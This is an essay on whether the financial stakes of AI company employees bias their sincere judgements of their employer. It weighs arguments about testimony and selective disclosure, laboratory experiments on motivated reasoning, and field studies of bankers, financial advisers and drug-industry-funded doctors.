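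Employees' bias would matter less if an outsider knew how large it was. Suppose he knew that employees judged independently, and that 95% would endorse their company if it was net positive and 75% if it was net negative. If he asked a hundred of them and 76 endorsed it, he should conclude that it was net negative, even though about three quarters of them had told him the opposite. In practice nobody knows these figures. An approval rate of 85% could come from a good company whose employees are mildly biased or a bad one whose employees are strongly biased, and he couldn't find out which by asking more employees.

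An essay on the website Read the Sequences illustrates the problem with an urn of seventy white balls and thirty red ones. Someone who draws ten balls at random may misjudge the proportions, but the error tends to shrink as they draw more. If the white balls are heavier and sink to the bottom, a larger sample from the top can be as misleading as a small one.

### Can the listener just check the argument?

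If the employee gives her reasons as well as her verdict, the listener may be able to stop relying on her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, explains why in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and usually makes the pavement slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%. Learning that it is also night doesn't change that, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

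In Yudkowsky's account, the truth of a claim affects what an expert believes through the arguments available for it, so a listener who fully knows those arguments learns little more from the expert's belief. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent make equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist is at most slightly more credible. A speaker's stake likewise matters less when the listener knows the arguments.

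Yudkowsky names some limits. The listener must be able to follow the argument to learn anything from it. Some steps rest on intuitions that take thirty years of experience to acquire. A good authority is also more likely to know of any contrary evidence, which nobody can discover by studying only the evidence she mentions. A stake makes this last problem worse, because an employee may know of contrary evidence and have a reason to leave it out.

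### Arguments that an advocate has chosen

In Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007), an auctioneer is selling two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs hint at which one it is. For example, a blue stamp is more common on boxes with diamonds. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B bids higher. The arguer first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out those that favour box A.

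Yudkowsky points out that the arguer wrote the conclusion before considering any of the signs. The conclusion would have been the same whatever the signs were, so it is evidence only of who paid more. A curious inquirer who lists all the signs first, and then writes down an 85% probability for box B, would have reached a different number if the signs had been different.

This goes slightly too far if it means that a listener learns nothing from the arguer's case. As dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, it is usually harder to argue convincingly for something false. A good case from an advocate is therefore some evidence for the claim, though weaker evidence than the same case from an impartial person.

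What the listener should make of selected facts depends on how the speaker selected them. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) has a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything. Three possible rules for choosing what to report show how widely it can vary:

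- The speaker decided before flipping to report those three flips, whatever they were. The probability is 89%.
- The speaker wanted to make the coin look biased towards heads, and would have reported three heads whenever there were at least three to report. The probability is 59%.
- The speaker reports every head and never mentions tails. The other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 6%.

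The report is true in all three cases. An employee who describes three good things her company has done may also be telling the truth, but someone at almost any large company could name three. Asking her for the three most harmful things it has done would give the listener a better idea of how she chooses her examples.

The existence of a paid advocate can itself be evidence. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's essay noted that knowing there is a clever arguer may change a listener's opinion even before the arguer speaks. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky suggests that owners might hire an advocate because they expect a strong case, or bid high for one because they fear a weak case. The first would be a reason for more confidence and the second for less, so a listener would need to know something about the owners to tell which applies. He learns even less from an ordinary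 salary, since companies pay nearly everyone who works for them.

Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Someone annoyed by an employee's argument for her AI company has probably followed the dispute for some time and already knows the best arguments against the company. He has no reason to suppose that she is hiding others, so he should give the facts she mentions their ordinary weight. Newcomers who have heard only one side need to be the most suspicious.

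### What can a listener infer from silence?

Economists study this problem with disclosure games, models in which a speaker can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Milgrom's example is a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. At equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing strategy, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything that matters to the purchase.

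Suppose every AI company has a safety score from 1 to 10, which it may publish or keep private. A company with a 10 will publish it. Outsiders then know that any company that stays silent has at most a 9, so a company with a 9 will publish too, to avoid being mistaken for a company with a lower score. The same reasoning applies to an 8, and so on down, until only companies with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and it is still the field's standard starting point. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) summarises it as "skepticism toward silence forces full revelation".

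Unravelling depends on outsiders knowing that a score exists. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes in its review of earlier models that full disclosure fails when the listener doesn't know how much evidence the speaker has and the speaker can't prove that she has no more. An employee is usually in this position. Her silence about a safety test might mean that it went badly, that nobody ran it, or that her contract forbids her to discuss it. If a company announces its tests before running them, its later silence is much easier to interpret.

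Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest item he saw. The same reasoning is useful for reading a list of a company's achievements. If the fifth item on a list of five is trivial, the company probably had nothing impressive left to add.

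Real listeners tend to be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player held private information and another had to guess it. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the guessers were not suspicious enough when the informed player stayed silent, unless they got repeated feedback.

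Hearing from an opponent can help, since each side has a reason to reveal what the other conceals. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a sophisticated and well-informed listener may not need competition between the parties. For other listeners, competition is not generally enough, although it works better if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Employees and critics of an AI company take opposite sides on whether it does good or harm, but both may prefer to think that the company matters a great deal, so neither has much reason to bring up evidence that it makes little difference.

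### When the believer is oneself

An outsider can make an employee's stake matter less by checking her argument himself, but she can't do the same by rechecking it, just as Ballantyne's pilot can't detect a shortage of oxygen by rechecking her sums.

She may also be her own clever arguer. Yudkowsky says he meant *The Bottom Line* as a caution about one's own thinking, and gives the example of a driver whose brakes squeal. If the driver doesn't want to pay for new ones, he can look for reasons why the car might not need fixing. However good those reasons are, his safety depends on the rule he used to choose his conclusion, which was "Never repair anything expensive."

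Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc.*, considers a remedy he calls the Simple Thermometer Model. People treat their own initial opinion as an instrument reading. As under Vavova's principle, they judge the opinion's reliability without relying on the reasoning behind it. In one of his examples, Carmen solves a logic puzzle and then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that makes people get such puzzles wrong 20% of the time. Her reasoning still seems flawless to her, but she should be only about 80% confident in her answer.

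The correction should depend on the direction of the error. Christensen describes a forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and then learns that wishful thinking often distorts her forecasts. She is planning a picnic and hopes it stays dry, so she should raise her estimate. An employee who suspects that her pay has made her too favourable to her company should become less favourable. Suppose that, without her own reasoning, she would be 50% confident that the company is net positive, and that the invented figures for paid judges describe people like her. Her conviction that it is net positive then justifies a confidence of about 56%.

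That is a severe correction, and it would apply equally to an employee who reasoned excellently and one who reasoned poorly. Christensen acknowledges that the model runs into intuitive difficulties. White discusses another in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009). People who treat themselves as thermometers can't reasonably trust their own convictions over someone else's unless they already have reason to think themselves more reliable. An employee might have such a reason if she had seen important evidence that the other person had not.

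Testimony counts for more when it goes against the speaker's interests, and the same is true of an AI company employee's own conclusions. If she concludes that her company does harm, despite what she would lose by believing it, she should take that conclusion more seriously than she would if she worked elsewhere.

If she does correct her own opinion, her listeners need to know. Suppose the arguments alone would leave her 80% confident, but she lowers that to 60% because of her shares and tells a friend 60%. If the friend then discounts the 60% because of her shares, the two of them have corrected for the same bias twice.

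## Do financial stakes change what people sincerely believe in experiments?

An experimenter can measure how often a stake changes people's verdicts by giving some people a stake at random and comparing their verdicts with the others'. Random assignment rules out selective hiring as an explanation for any difference. If a coin toss makes someone the seller's adviser, she can't have taken the job because she already admired his product.

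Random assignment doesn't show whether a biased answer is a sincere belief or a lie, though. An adviser on commission may praise a product she thinks is poor. Experimenters therefore ask her for a second answer, which her client will never see, and pay her if it is accurate. If that answer also favors the product, she probably believes it.

The payment has to make honest answers the most profitable. In one common scheme, people say how confident they are in a statement, and their chance of winning a prize is 1 minus the square of their error. Suppose someone is 70% confident. If she says so, her chance of winning is 1 − 0.3², or 91%, if the statement is true, and 1 − 0.7², or 51%, if it is false. Given her 70% confidence, she should expect to win 79% of the time. If she says 90% instead, that falls to 75%. With a €5 prize, exaggerating costs her only 20 cents on average, which she might happily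 pay to avoid looking inconsistent. It helps to check whether people's answers change when the prize is larger.

Another test is to give everyone the same stake and the same evidence, but tell some people about their stake before they read the evidence and others only afterwards. Both groups have the same reason to lie when they answer, so if the people who knew about the stake first give more biased answers, the stake must have affected how they read the evidence.

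### Reading the evidence with a stake in mind

Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer used the timing test in 1995. Their participants played the two sides in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They read the case file, predicted how much a judge would award, and said what settlement would be fair. Some learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others learned afterward.

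The two sides disagreed more when they had known their roles from the start. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, calculate that knowing early widened the gap by 0.93 standard deviations for the judge's award and by 1.09 for the fair settlement. A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread, and a shift of one is large enough to move someone from the middle of a group past about a third of its members.

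In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) argue that the bias arises because people evaluate evidence selectively. A defendant might dwell on a remark about the motorcyclist's speed and skim one about the driver's eyesight. Babcock and Loewenstein also conclude that the bias is an important cause of failed negotiations, and that reducing it makes failure less common. Someone who was only bluffing about the judge's decision could have backed down before the talks failed, so the failures are a further sign that people believed their own predictions.

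Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found a bias of 0.39 standard deviations for the award and 0.65 for the fair settlement. These effects are still substantial, but on average they are about half the original size. Schwardmann and colleagues compared eight earlier laboratory experiments of this kind and knew of no exact replication of the other seven. Some of those effects might also shrink if repeated.

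In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen asked 900 online workers to act as financial advisers and offered them a commission for recommending a particular one of two investments. Some advisers learned about the commission before they reviewed the investments and others afterwards. The share who said the client would prefer the investment with the commission differed by 34 percentage points between the two groups. The experimenters did not pay for accuracy on this question, so some advisers may have been defending a recommendation they didn't believe in.

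Deliberate deception is a weaker explanation for the results of an experiment by Chen and Gesche (2017), in which 99 people advised clients on an investment and also chose one for themselves. A commission for recommending one investment made advisers 17 percentage points more likely to buy it with their own money. An adviser can mislead a client to earn a commission, but she has no reason to mislead herself about where to put her own money.

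An employee who studied an AI company's record before she thought of working there resembles the litigants who read the file first. Her early opinion deserves more trust than one formed after the company made her an offer. But this applies only to her judgement of what she had read by then, because she will read every later safety report and news story knowing which side she is on.

### Working for someone who has a stake

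Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested for this kind of bias in 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer and decided whether to approve a company's accounts. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved the accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

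The auditors had unusual reasons to guard against bias. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. They also gained nothing by favouring an imaginary client. An eight-point difference under these conditions is notable, but Moore and colleagues did not ask the auditors for a separate private opinion, so the auditors may partly have been acting out the role.

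The private opinions come from two further experiments. The researchers recruited participants through newspaper advertisements and flyers on university campuses and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same information about a company that was for sale. The advisers first reported to their clients and then gave the experimenter a private valuation. They earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had given the company.

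In the first of these experiments, with 112 participants, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Moore and colleagues also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client to reward them with future business. The type of pay did not significantly affect the private valuations. Even advisers on the flat fee favoured their clients, although doing so earned them nothing and could cost them the $3.

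The 56 advisers were divided between two roles and three kinds of pay, which left about nine people in each combination, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. It does show that people can become biased towards a client without being paid to take the client's side. Moore and colleagues think that answering to someone whose wishes were obvious influenced the advisers more than the money did.

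They then recruited another 112 people, paid every adviser a flat fee and varied how well the advisers knew their clients. The sellers' advisers again gave higher private valuations, averaging $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million for the buyers' advisers. Valuations favoured the client by $1.4 million when the adviser had never met the client and by $3.5 million when they had met, but that difference could have been due to chance. A few minutes of friendly conversation with the client had no detectable effect compared with sitting next to the client and exchanging paperwork.

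An AI company could therefore stop granting shares, pay everyone a fixed wage, and still employ people who sincerely interpret the evidence in the company's favor.

Some of this bias may come from memory rather than from wanting a particular answer. The advisers had just written reports on behalf of their clients. Moore and colleagues suggest that this made arguments for the client's side easier to recall, so the advisers gave them too much weight. If so, an adviser could reason carefully from the arguments that occur to her and still reach a biased conclusion, because too few of them favor the other side.

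The advisers partly recognised the problem. In the first of these two experiments, when Moore and colleagues asked how far their role had shifted their private valuations, the buyers' advisers estimated that it had lowered them by about $0.13 million. Their valuations were on average $4.2 million below the experts'. In the second, 57% of the advisers bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', and only 25% were right.

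### Persuading other people

Debating competitions provide a more natural test, with people who are good at arguing and do it by choice. The organisers announce a motion, assign each team to a side at random, and allow 15 minutes to prepare without research. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, first between preparation and the start of the debate, and again when it ended.

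Some of the questions were about facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for the United Kingdom. Across all the motions, debaters who were about to argue for a motion gave facts that helped it a probability about 7 percentage points higher than debaters who were about to argue against it. There was no gap before the organisers assigned the sides.

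Debaters also estimated the chance that the side supporting the motion would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, and here the gap was about 6 points. This question left out the debater's own room, so she couldn't justify her confidence by her own skill. To test whether values changed too, the researchers asked debaters to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion. They found no clear effect on donations made before the debate.

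Each gap is the distance between two opposing sides. Experienced judges who had no side gave factual estimates between those of the two groups, and the researchers concluded that both sides had moved about equally. Having a side therefore moved the average debater's factual beliefs by only three or four points.

Hearing the opposition for an hour did little to bring the two sides' beliefs together. After the debate, the gap was 5 points on factual questions and 8 on who was likely to win, and neither had changed by a statistically significant amount. Debaters at the online competitions could now list more arguments for the opposing side, so they had been listening. When the researchers repeated factual questions on the second day of these competitions, four fifths of the post-debate gap remained.

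Schwardmann and colleagues think that debaters collect arguments for their own side while preparing and then fail to allow for how one-sided those arguments are. They also found that debaters received higher scores when their beliefs matched the side they had drawn. Believing a case may make someone better at presenting it, which would give people who persuade for a living a reason to believe what they say.

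Having to persuade others can also change what people believe about themselves. In a 2019 experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele with 688 participants, some people knew that they would later have to convince others that they had done well on an intelligence test. They became about 6 points more confident that they had. In the same year, Solda and colleagues had 600 online workers make a similar case in writing and found a much weaker effect, about two thirds of one correct answer on a scale that ran to 31.

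If persuading others is an important cause, the risk differs among employees of the same AI company. A recruiter who describes the company's mission to candidates every week is much like a debater. An engineer who maintains the payroll system rarely has to argue for the company, although she may still have to justify her job to her friends.

### Wanting something to be true

The litigants, advisers and debaters all had a side to argue for. In other experiments, researchers left out the client and the audience and paid people more if one thing turned out to be true than if another did. These experiments provide much weaker evidence that money biases belief.

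Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, tested 222 people in London and Berlin. A computer chose one of two urns, one containing five blue balls and three red, the other five red and three blue. Participants knew the starting odds, saw five balls drawn one at a time with replacement, and stated after each draw how likely it was that the computer had chosen the mostly blue urn. Some participants would receive £10 if the chosen urn was mostly blue and 10p if it was mostly red. The others would receive the same amount for either urn.

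Participants for whom blue balls were good news, because they stood to win £10, did not give blue balls significantly more weight than red ones. On average, their estimates were close to what Bayes' rule requires. Barron also checked whether some people gave more weight to good news and others to bad, which would cancel out in the average, and found no sizeable group of either kind.

A person who stands to gain £10 if blue wins has a reason to understate her confidence in blue, because doing so earns her a little more if blue loses. Such hedging could conceal wishful thinking. Barron measured how much each participant misreported known probabilities under the same payments, and corrected for it. The result was the same with and without the correction.

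Coutts (2017) found in *Good News and Bad News are Still News* that people gave more weight to bad news than to good. In Barron's count of related experiments by economists, three found that people favoured good news, three bad news, and five, including his own, neither. The studies in which only money was at stake generally found no preference for good news. Results were more mixed for flattering beliefs, such as beliefs about one's own intelligence or attractiveness.

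Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, noticed that nearly all such laboratory experiments had offered people something to gain. They ran five experiments with 1,714 participants and, in the first four, threatened them with a loss. On each trial, participants said which of two patterns appeared on a screen, such as stripes tilted left or right. One of the patterns carried a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or, in most of the experiments, of losing money. Their answers did not affect that risk, and they could earn a bonus for a correct answer, so they did best by looking carefully.

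Participants identified harmless patterns correctly 78% of the time and threatening ones 70% of the time. The gap ranged from about 4 to 17 percentage points across the four experiments. In the fifth, the researchers described the outcomes to some participants as losses and to others as gains. Participants showed wishful thinking about losses but were somewhat pessimistic about gains.

Worsnip distinguishes wanting something to be true from wanting to believe it. Barron's participants wanted the urn to be mostly blue because they would receive £10 if it was. Employees gain from holding and defending a belief, as advisers and debaters do, and their salaries don't depend in the same way on whether it is true. Barron's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that money distorts all reasoning, but a weaker reason to think that an employee's judgement of her employer is sound.

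The difference between gains and losses may matter more. A candidate comparing job offers thinks about what she would gain by joining. After five years at the company, she thinks about what she would lose by leaving, including unvested shares and perhaps most of her friends. If the prospect of a loss encourages wishful thinking more than the prospect of a gain does, her judgement could be at greater risk after five years than when she was choosing the job, even if the sums are identical.

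### What makes the bias larger or smaller?

Larger stakes have not reliably produced larger biases. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10p to £5, participants reported more anxiety, but their wishful thinking rose by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance. Barron points out that Coutts varied the stakes up to $80 and did not find that they mattered. These sums are too small to show what a fortune in shares would do, but the results make it risky to assume that someone with ten times as many shares is ten times as biased, or that someone with very few is unbiased.

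Paying people more for accuracy usually fails to remove the bias. Schwardmann and colleagues randomly raised the prize for some questions from €5 to €50. The gap between debaters' factual beliefs did not shrink, and the results were too imprecise to tell whether the gap in confidence in their side did. This makes it less likely that debaters were exaggerating to look consistent, since doing so would have cost them ten times as much. On a €50 question, the average debater's expected winnings were about €2 lower than those of judges who had no side.

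Engelmann and colleagues raised the accuracy bonus up to 200-fold. In their first three experiments, participants reported concentrating harder but became neither more accurate nor less prone to wishful thinking. In the fourth, participants had up to 40 seconds, long enough to do some counting, to judge whether an array of 100 dots contained more red or more blue. A larger bonus reduced wishful thinking among those who responded by working harder and becoming more accurate.

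Trying harder seems to help when there is something to count. An employee who wonders whether the world would be safer without her company has nothing comparable to count, and thinking longer may only give her more arguments to choose from.

Ambiguous evidence leaves more room for bias. In all four pattern experiments, participants showed more wishful thinking when the patterns were harder to identify. In the experiment with electric shocks, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest. Barron's urn experiment left little to interpret, since everyone knew exactly how much evidence each ball provided. But ambiguity can't explain every difference between experiments. Barron notes that studies in which people had to form their own starting estimates have also produced conflicting results on whether people favour good news.

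Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed less than half as much bias about facts as the others, but just as much about which side would win. Judges at the online competitions expected a gap of 7.7 points in confidence about the winning side, and the actual gap was 7.2, so a community can evidently know about a bias without getting rid of it.

### From an hour in a laboratory to years in a job

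Schwardmann and colleagues found an average effect on debaters of 0.18 standard deviations across their three measures, about a fifth of the average in the laboratory experiments they reviewed. To explain the difference, they suggest that researchers may have chosen laboratory topics that left plenty of room for bias, and that journals may prefer striking results.

The true difference is probably a little smaller, because the laboratory average counts the 34-point gap in *Bribing the Self* as an effect of 1.5 standard deviations. With two groups of equal size, a 34-point difference on a yes-or-no question can't exceed about 0.9 standard deviations. Even so, applying the original laboratory figures directly to working life would probably exaggerate the bias.

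The auditors' results give a more realistic figure for professional judgement. Suppose again that an unpaid judge has an 80% chance of endorsing a net-positive company and a 30% chance of endorsing a harmful one. If working for the company added eight percentage points to each figure, as it did to the auditors' approvals, an employee's chances would be 88% and 38%. Her endorsement would then raise a listener's confidence that the company is net-positive from 50% to 70%, while the unpaid judge's would raise it to 73%. On this evidence alone, the listener should discount the employee's endorsement only slightly.

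The lay advisers were much more biased. If their private valuations followed a bell curve, about 69% of the sellers' advisers and 21% of the buyers' advisers in the first of the two experiments would have valued the company above the experts' $14 million. Unlike the auditors, they had a real client and no professional training in resisting a client's wishes. It is hard to say whether an AI researcher judging her own employer is more like the auditors or the lay advisers. She may be an expert on the technology, but she probably has no training in judging whether an institution is good for the world.

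Small biases could also accumulate over years in a job. Suppose an employee sees ten pieces of evidence in her company's favour and ten against it. Each favourable piece should multiply her odds by 1.2, and each unfavourable piece should divide them by 1.2. If she starts out 50% confident, she should end there. Now suppose she reads the evidence with a slight bias, multiplying by 1.25 for each favourable piece and dividing by only 1.15 for each unfavourable one. After one piece of each kind she is 52% confident, and after all twenty she is 70% confident.

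These numbers are invented, and no experiment has followed people long enough to show whether bias builds up in this way. Engelmann and colleagues looked for a trend over dozens of trials and found no consistent one. Wishful thinking seemed to fade as people got used to electric shocks, though this could have been chance. It grew in one of the experiments with monetary losses. An employee might likewise get used to the thought that her company could be doing harm, and consider it more calmly.

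A career also differs from an experiment in ways that could protect her. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and couldn't look anything up, while an employee has years to read the critics, talk to people at other companies and see whether her predictions come true. But nobody can pay her for getting the answer right the way the experimenters paid for correct answers to their factual questions.

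## Do paid professionals believe what suits their employers?

Researchers can't assign people to careers at random, so studies of real occupations are harder to interpret than experiments. If bankers sound more optimistic than other people about the mortgages they sell, the work may have made them optimistic, banks may hire optimists, or the bankers may be keeping their doubts to themselves. What they say at work isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. What they do with their own money can show whether they mean what they say, but not how they came to believe it.

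### Securitisation managers and their own homes

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans and sold investors rights to the repayments, a business called securitisation. Many people assume the bankers knew American house prices were about to collapse and carried on because their bonuses depended on it. The official inquiry into the crisis wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions".

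Cheng, Raina and Xiong (*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, 2014) tested whether people in the mortgage securities business expected the housing crash by looking up the homes they bought and sold for themselves. A banker who expects a crash might go on selling mortgage bonds, since other people will bear the losses, but she has no reason to buy a second house at the top of the market. A home is usually a large part of what a family owns, and nobody at work rewards her for misjudging its value. Her shares in the bank would be a worse guide to her beliefs, because employees also hold their company's shares out of loyalty.

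Cheng and colleagues drew 400 midlevel managers from the registration list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors who traded mortgage securities and had to understand their prices. The researchers compared them with 400 equity analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders. The analysts worked for similar firms and also did well in the boom, but had less reason to know about housing. A second comparison group of 400 lawyers, none of them in real estate, represented prosperous people outside finance. The researchers used public records to track everyone's home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010.

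House prices across twenty American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. A manager who foresaw the fall could have sold a home late in the boom, or at least put off buying another. The table gives the number of transactions per 100 homeowners in each group.

| Transaction | Year | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
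| | 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| | 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought an additional home or moved to a dearer one | 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| | 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| | 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest exception is 2005, when managers bought more than analysts did. The gap widened slightly when Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and whether people already owned several homes. It was also larger in Southern California, where prices rose and fell much further than in New York, although that comparison includes only 52 people.

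The managers lost money by trading. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's return with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. All three groups would have done better not to trade, but the managers fell short by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts. Managers who issued mortgage securities, and so had the best chance to know what was in them, did 6 points worse than managers who bought them. People at the firms whose shares fell furthest, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, also did worse than people at the firms that held up best. If the people closest to the trouble had known about it, one would expect the opposite.

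The managers may have had doubts about housing but bought anyway because they had large bonuses to spend, though the income figures, while rough, show no sign of caution. Their average income at the time of purchase rose by about $92,000 between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with $57,000 for the analysts. But a manager who expected housing to crash should also have expected her bonuses to stop, and chosen a cheaper house relative to her income. The managers' purchases cost 3.2 times their income before the boom and 3.4 times during it, and the analysts' ratio rose by the same amount.

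The managers sold more homes than the analysts in 2007 and 2008, but the extra sales came mainly from managers who had lost their jobs, so the difference doesn't look like good timing.

The records don't cover the managers' other finances, so some may have bet against housing in other ways, though doing so was difficult and expensive. The records also don't show what the managers thought of subprime loans, the risky loans to borrowers with poor credit. In emails that emerged in later lawsuits, people in the business called their own products garbage. Someone could think that a particular bundle of loans was garbage and still believe that the price of her own house would keep rising. The study is therefore evidence against a general, knowing deception about the housing market, but it doesn't rule out many smaller ones.

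### Why didn't they see it coming?

A blog post about the study, Marginal Revolution's *Further evidence that the housing crisis was about screwy beliefs* (2014), contrasts such beliefs with "moral hazard", which means taking risks because somebody else will bear the losses. But the study doesn't clear the bonuses of blame, because if a bonus makes a banker sincerely optimistic, the bonus and the belief are both at fault. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that bad incentives can distort beliefs, and that their tests can't show why the managers were unaware.

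Pay is one possible explanation. Colleagues may also have reassured one another, or people who were already enthusiastic about housing may have been more likely to go into mortgage finance. A reasonable person with all the managers' information might have missed the bubble too, which would explain why the managers did no better than the analysts, but not why they bought more in 2005.

In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers, who understood housing but did not work in securitisation, had done better with their homes than securitisation managers. This suggests that people who understood housing could see some warning signs. But real estate lawyers also earn more when houses are selling, so they had a stake too, and the comparison is not in the main text of the published paper.

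### Advisers who take their own advice

Financial advisers often recommend funds with high fees, and the usual explanation is that they profit from the sale. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) studied a large sample of Canadian advisers and found that they typically invested their own money as they advised their clients to. The advisers traded frequently, chased funds that had recently done well, and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. Their net returns were about −3% a year, similar to their clients'.

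The advisers continued to hold expensive portfolios after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to convince. This suggests that they hadn't bought bad funds just to tell clients that they owned them too. In an earlier draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues also calculated that the advisers would have done better by copying their clients' portfolios exactly, so they were not saving the good investments for themselves. The draft describes much of their advice as "well-meaning, but misguided".

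This is strong evidence that the advisers were sincere, but weaker evidence about what persuaded them. Chen and Gesche's experiment showed that a commission can change what advisers buy for themselves, and commissions may have had the same effect on the Canadian advisers. Their firms may also have trained them badly, or the job may attract people who like picking funds.

If pay helped produce their beliefs, they kept those beliefs after the pay stopped. A person who has left a company is free to speak, but she may still see it much as she learned to while working there. This could be true of an AI researcher who keeps her old opinion after leaving.

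### Doctors and drug companies

In the mid-1990s, doctors argued over whether calcium-channel antagonists, a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs, were safe. Stelfox and colleagues collected articles on the dispute and asked the authors about their financial relationships with drug companies (*Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, 1998). Among authors who supported using the drugs, 96% had a financial relationship with a company that made them, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics.

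These percentages measure how many supporters had ties, but a reader usually knows about an author's ties and wants to know how likely that author is to be a supporter. If there had been equal numbers of supporters and critics, and no neutral authors, 72% of the authors with ties would have been supporters, compared with 6% of those without. Still, more than a third of the critics had taken money from companies that made the drugs they were criticising, so the money didn't dictate everybody's opinion.

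In a newer study of the same kind, *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors' Positions on Harms of Varenicline*, Fabbri, Nejstgaard and colleagues (2021) compared articles with and without industry funding or ties. The 221 articles were opinion pieces and informal reviews about varenicline, a Pfizer drug that helps people stop smoking. Among those that discussed psychiatric side effects, 67% of the articles with ties minimised the risk, compared with 20% of the rest. Only one of the 80 articles with ties took a negative view of the drug overall.

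The payments may have changed what these authors believed. But a company will prefer speakers and consultants who already like its drug, and Fabbri and colleagues note that companies hire influential experts whose views are favourable. Years of prescribing a drug with good results may give a doctor a strong opinion of it and also lead the company to offer a consulting contract. Some of the articles may not express their authors' views, since companies often pay agencies to write favourable pieces that academics then publish under their own names. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what the authors thought before the first payment. They could also look at personal choices comparable to the securitisation managers' houses, such as which pills the doctors took for their own blood pressure.

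Even a large gap between paid and unpaid authors doesn't show which group was wrong. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration removed its boxed warning about varenicline's psychiatric effects, after a large trial run by the manufacturers at its request found less risk than suspected. Some experts objected that the trial was too small to detect differences in serious events. But the paid authors may have been closer to the truth on this question than the unpaid ones.

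The 67% and the 20% can't serve as the figures for a paid and an unpaid judge in Bayes' rule, because all these authors were writing about one drug. The study doesn't show how often authors with ties would have minimised a risk that later proved serious. Finding out would require many disputes about different drugs, all since settled by later evidence.

The largest body of evidence concerns research, where money can influence findings as well as opinions. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if 50% of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, 67% of the sponsored ones would. The reviewers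 rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

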